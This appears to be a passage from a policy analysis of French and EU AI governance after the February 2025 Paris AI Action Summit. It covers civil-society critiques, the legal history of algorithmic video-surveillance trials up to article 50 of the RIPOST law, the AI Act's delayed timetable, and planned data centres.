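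La Quadrature du Net does not define "techno-fascism", and its evidence for the term consists of Trump's repeal of Biden's AI rules, Vance's remark and the politics of two of Mistral's investors. That evidence may be relevant to the United States, but linking a European investment race to fascism would require an argument about state power over individuals. The group could have drawn one from its years of work on police cameras and benefit scoring, but it did not. The English text of its article does not mention the police or contain the word "surveillance".

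This is strange for a group that had introduced its AI campaign, a few months earlier, as following on from Technopolice and France Contrôle. It is stranger still because an amendment to extend the trial of algorithmic cameras was before Parliament that same month. Perhaps the group thought its readers already knew its position on cameras. Its critique of the summit is economic and environmental, with a political warning.

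### Was the summit silent on rights?

Other organisations made the charge of silence more directly. In a pre-summit press kit, Amnesty International (2025) predicted that the meeting would largely ignore how AI threatens fundamental rights by restricting freedom and reinforcing discrimination. Civil-society organisations made a similar prediction in an op-ed in Le Monde (2025), separate from the Hiatus manifesto. They added that focusing only on possible future existential risks was a decoy, because AI was already harming the most vulnerable people.

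Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. The declaration of the AI Action Summit (2025), which 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed, mentions human rights three times. The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based", and they stressed the need for a global reflection that would include human rights law and the protection of human rights. They also listed gender equality and consumer protection.

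The declaration does not mention surveillance, privacy, policing, facial recognition or discrimination. An introductory note in one published version, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), restricts the declaration to civil uses of AI. This explains why it omits weapons, on which some countries adopted a separate text in Paris, but not why it omits police surveillance, since police cameras in a railway station are a civil use. The declaration's language on rights also commits its signatories, which include China, to nothing specific.

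Chappaz told deputies in March that the summit had produced a joint declaration meant to regulate the use of algorithms in sensitive fields. The main declaration contains no such rules. She may have been thinking of the text on human control of weapons.

The organisers had a chance to discuss surveillance before the summit, at the hearing of 5 February. The communist deputy Jean-Paul Lecoq mentioned in passing that AI and city cameras were a worry for civil liberties. The green deputy Sabrina Sebaihi cited a United Nations report on facial recognition, racial profiling and the wrongful arrest of people of African descent, and asked whether states would act together against racism and sexism in AI. Nocetti replied that the summit and its side events would discuss discriminatory bias. Bouverot responded to neither point. Bayrou's plan has a similar gap. Its examples of AI at the interior ministry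 are transcribing interviews with children, helping with court cases and detecting forest fires early, but they do not include the software used to monitor crowds at the Olympics a few months earlier.

Rights did get some attention outside the main summit. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an official advisory body, published a report on a summit-week event with sessions on citizens' relations with the public administration, social dialogue at work and wider access to rights. In French administrative language, though, "access to rights" usually means help claiming benefits and services rather than protection from the police.

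On this point Amnesty's prediction was therefore more accurate than the wording of the declaration suggests, and it covers something La Quadrature du Net's own article leaves out. The organisations differ more over the remedy. Amnesty International and LDH signed the op-ed on AI and exploitation, which, according to the European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system*, called for human rights and environmental justice to be central to AI regulation. La Quadrature du Net has little faith in such regulation, and describes the AI Act as self-regulation under the industry's aegis. LDH also signed the Hiatus manifesto, so it evidently saw no contradiction between demanding better rules for AI and resisting its mass deployment.

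## Surveillance law, AI rules and data centres since the summit

In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)* (2025), the government asked deputies to extend the algorithmic video experiment, due to end on 31 March 2025, until 31 December 2027, and they agreed. The amendment is dated 6 February 2025, the day Bayrou presented his AI plan. La Quadrature du Net's article on the summit does not mention the amendment.

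The government argued that the software had proved relevant for some uses, but that the security services of SNCF and RATP had only had it since spring 2024 and had not reorganised enough to make good use of the alerts. That could explain why RATP passed on so few of its correct alerts, but a simpler possible explanation is that most of them were not worth passing on. Without waiting for the review by Senators Dumont and de La Gontrie, the government asked for 33 more months before considering whether to make the system permanent.

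### The ruling of April 2025

The government had attached the extension to a bill on security in public transport. Under article 45 of the French constitution, an amendment at first reading must have at least an indirect link with the bill. On 24 April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel found no such link and struck out the extension as a legislative rider, even though the software would have run in stations and trains, among other places.

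Levain (2025) soon cited the ruling in *Contribution extérieure*, a brief she sent to the Conseil for La Quadrature du Net on 27 May. She used it to challenge part of a drug-trafficking law that let intelligence services share information without prior authorisation, arguing that this clause, too, had been added through an unrelated amendment.

The April ruling mattered much less as a precedent on surveillance, because the judges had objected to the choice of bill and the government only needed to put the measure in a more suitable one. Still, the original authorisation had lapsed on 31 March 2025 and Parliament did not replace it until March 2026, so the 2023 law authorised no algorithmic video surveillance for almost a year.

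### An Olympic law that stopped short of the Olympics

The next bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), covered the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, and its article 35 revived the experiment. The Senate adopted the final text on 5 February 2026, completing the bill's passage through Parliament, and it became law on 20 March.

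This extension ran only to the end of 2027, more than two years before the Games. La Quadrature du Net called the Olympics a pretext, and the dates are its best evidence. In December 2025, a supporter of the extension acknowledged in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale that the dates did not cover the Games. The supporter argued that preparations for 2024 had started too late, which had limited the choice of software and the time to adjust it, and that France would repeat the mistake unless it began early. Starting early is a sensible way to prepare for an event, but the argument assumes that the software will be used at the Games, which the experiment was supposed to help decide.

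Véronique Riotton, who handled the security articles for the Assembly, told the joint committee that the text agreed by the two chambers strengthened the ethical support given to staff running the system. Her remarks appear in the committee's report, published by the Sénat.

LDH's *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (2026) argued that the authorities had made the lack of a convincing result during the Games their reason to prolong the trial.

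### Article 50 of the RIPOST law

The new end date lasted less than five months. By summer 2026 Parliament was debating RIPOST, a public-order bill best known for its measures on illegal raves, fireworks fired at police and the recreational use of nitrous oxide. An article on algorithmic video had been removed during the bill's passage, and the government restored it with an amendment dated 2 July. According to the customs union Solidaires Douanes (2026), the Assembly passed the bill on 15 July. Deputies took up the joint committee's version on 21 July.

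On 14 August the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law, RTL reported in *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The parts it faulted included rules on pseudonyms for police officers, which it found too imprecise in scope, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026). The video article remained in the published law as article 50.

It extends the experiment to 31 December 2030. The purpose and the ban on facial recognition are the same as in 2023. The places and the durations are what changed. The version deputies had before them in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 21 juillet 2026* (2026) sets these limits:

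| Where the software may run | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|
| Venues of exposed sporting, recreational, cultural or other events, their surroundings, and the public transport and roads serving them | One month, renewable |
| Buildings and places open to the public that are exposed by their nature to a permanent risk, and their surroundings | As long as the permit for the cameras themselves |
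| Buildings and places open to the public that are exposed because of exceptional circumstances, and their surroundings | The expected length of those circumstances, up to three months, renewable |
| Cameras on drones and other aircraft | As long as the permit for the aircraft's cameras |

The interior minister draws up the list of buildings and places by ministerial order. Prefects must suspend an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold.

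The word "events" in the first row is new and broad. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), the government explained that it meant events that are not sporting, recreational or cultural, "for example" political ones such as an international summit. The Paris AI Action Summit would have been hard to fit into the 2023 wording, but a successor at the Grand Palais would now fit easily if the prefect considered it particularly exposed. The article does not define an event, so a large political rally would apparently qualify on the same condition.

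For the listed places, the government's example was a tourist site.

### "Small steps"

In its assessment *Loi RIPOST adoptée*, published on 9 September 2026, La Quadrature du Net describes a "strategy of small steps" that installs the technology gradually and prevents any real public debate. The group points out that prefects have read the required "risks" very broadly, authorising the software for Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches. It argues that any town in France might be affected, since nobody outside the ministry yet knew which buildings would be on the list.

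The group also writes that authorisations can now last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists, which could make surveillance almost permanent. This understates the group's case, because the three-month limit applies only to places facing exceptional circumstances. At a site the minister considers permanently exposed, the authorisation lasts as long as the camera permit, which in France is normally five years. A single authorisation could therefore cover the rest of the experiment.

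The government's reasons were more modest than the article's provisions. It said that Dumont and de La Gontrie had recommended the wider scope, and that testing in more varied and more frequent situations would make the final evaluation more useful. This argument has some merit, since a busy tourist site on an ordinary day would be a better test than the heavily policed Olympics.

But a better test needs a few well-chosen sites and a count of what the software misses. Article 50 provides for neither. It sets no maximum number of sites, and the minister can keep adding more.

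The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, had pressed for renewal in 2024 as Paris police prefect. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026), he called algorithmic video one of the "indispensable" tools of the security forces, and said the experiment should last longer and cover more. He also insisted that the bill harmed no public freedoms, and cited the Conseil d'État's opinion in support. Since he already considers the tool indispensable, any finding in 2030 seems unlikely to change his mind. In his amendment, he cited no incident that the software might have prevented during the year it had no legal basis.

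La Quadrature's complaint about debate is only partly fair. Both chambers discussed the bill and adopted more than 300 amendments. But Nuñez gave algorithmic video surveillance two sentences in his opening speech, and La Quadrature notes that the measures against raves took much of the attention.

Longer authorisations, lasting years, may give litigants such as La Quadrature du Net time to challenge them while they are still in force, though nobody seems to have intended this. In an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, deputies cited the Défenseure des droits, who had found that prefects published several orders only the day before the software went live. A judge could not rule in time, and a month later the orders were no longer in force.

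### Shops and number plates

Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's camp, tried to use the RIPOST bill to legalise software that analyses shoppers' movements for signs of theft, but the joint committee rejected his amendment. The Assemblée nationale had adopted a separate bill on the subject, which would require shops to inform the public, but La Quadrature du Net describes its progress as stalled. The group says such software remains in wide use even though both the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found it illegal.

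The RIPOST law may affect more people through its rules on number-plate cameras. By the group's account, articles 44 and 45 extend the storage of plate readings to a year, let officers consult a vehicle's past movements outside a judicial investigation, and allow the intelligence services to analyse those movements by algorithm. Each reading identifies a car, and usually its owner, whereas a fall detector at a station can work without identifying anyone.

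### Was the AI Act cut back?

None of this required loosening European law. The AI Act restricts police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, and the French experiment avoids that restriction by excluding biometrics. La Quadrature du Net had forecast deregulation of the Act itself.

La Quadrature du Net soon had evidence of European leaders' intentions. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. Its main change to the AI Act was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing and public benefits, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

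This delay affects the part of the Act most relevant to the group's own cases. The Act classifies systems as high-risk if authorities use them to decide who receives essential benefits or must repay them. It is debatable whether this includes the family-benefits score, which only selects files for checking. The 2024 text already gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line, so the omnibus probably harms French claimants less than the new dates suggest.

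Other parts of the Act took effect on time. Its prohibitions, which cover some forms of social scoring among other practices, began to apply on 2 February 2025, eight days before the summit. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

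So the group was right that European leaders would weaken the timetable. Its description of the Act as self-regulation has some basis, because most makers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. But the description is a poor fit for the largest AI companies, which the group worries about most, because a regulator can now fine them.

### Data centres

The government had put planning privileges for data centres in its simplification bill, which moved more slowly than Macron's "Notre-Dame approach" implied. The Assembly did not pass its version until 17 June 2025, four months after the summit. During the debate, La Quadrature du Net campaigned against the data-centre article and called for a moratorium on building large centres.

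The summit's pledges had meanwhile begun to become projects. In May 2025 the Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chip designer Nvidia announced an AI campus near Paris with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. They intended to start building in the second half of 2026 and open it in 2028. At full power all year, the campus would use about 12 terawatt-hours, about 14% of the electricity France exported in 2024. One such site fits what Macron told investors about the national surplus, but half a dozen would use most of it. The partners are also better evidence for the group's complaint about sovereignty than the two American investors it had named in February, because Mistral would depend on a foreign fund for capital and a foreign supplier for chips.

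Macron's case for French electricity implies an objection to a moratorium, since a data centre that France refuses may be built in a country that would run it on gas or coal. The objection is strong on emissions if the centre would be built anyway, but it is a weaker answer to residents near the Marseille docks. It also wouldn't persuade La Quadrature, which doubts that much of this computing is needed.
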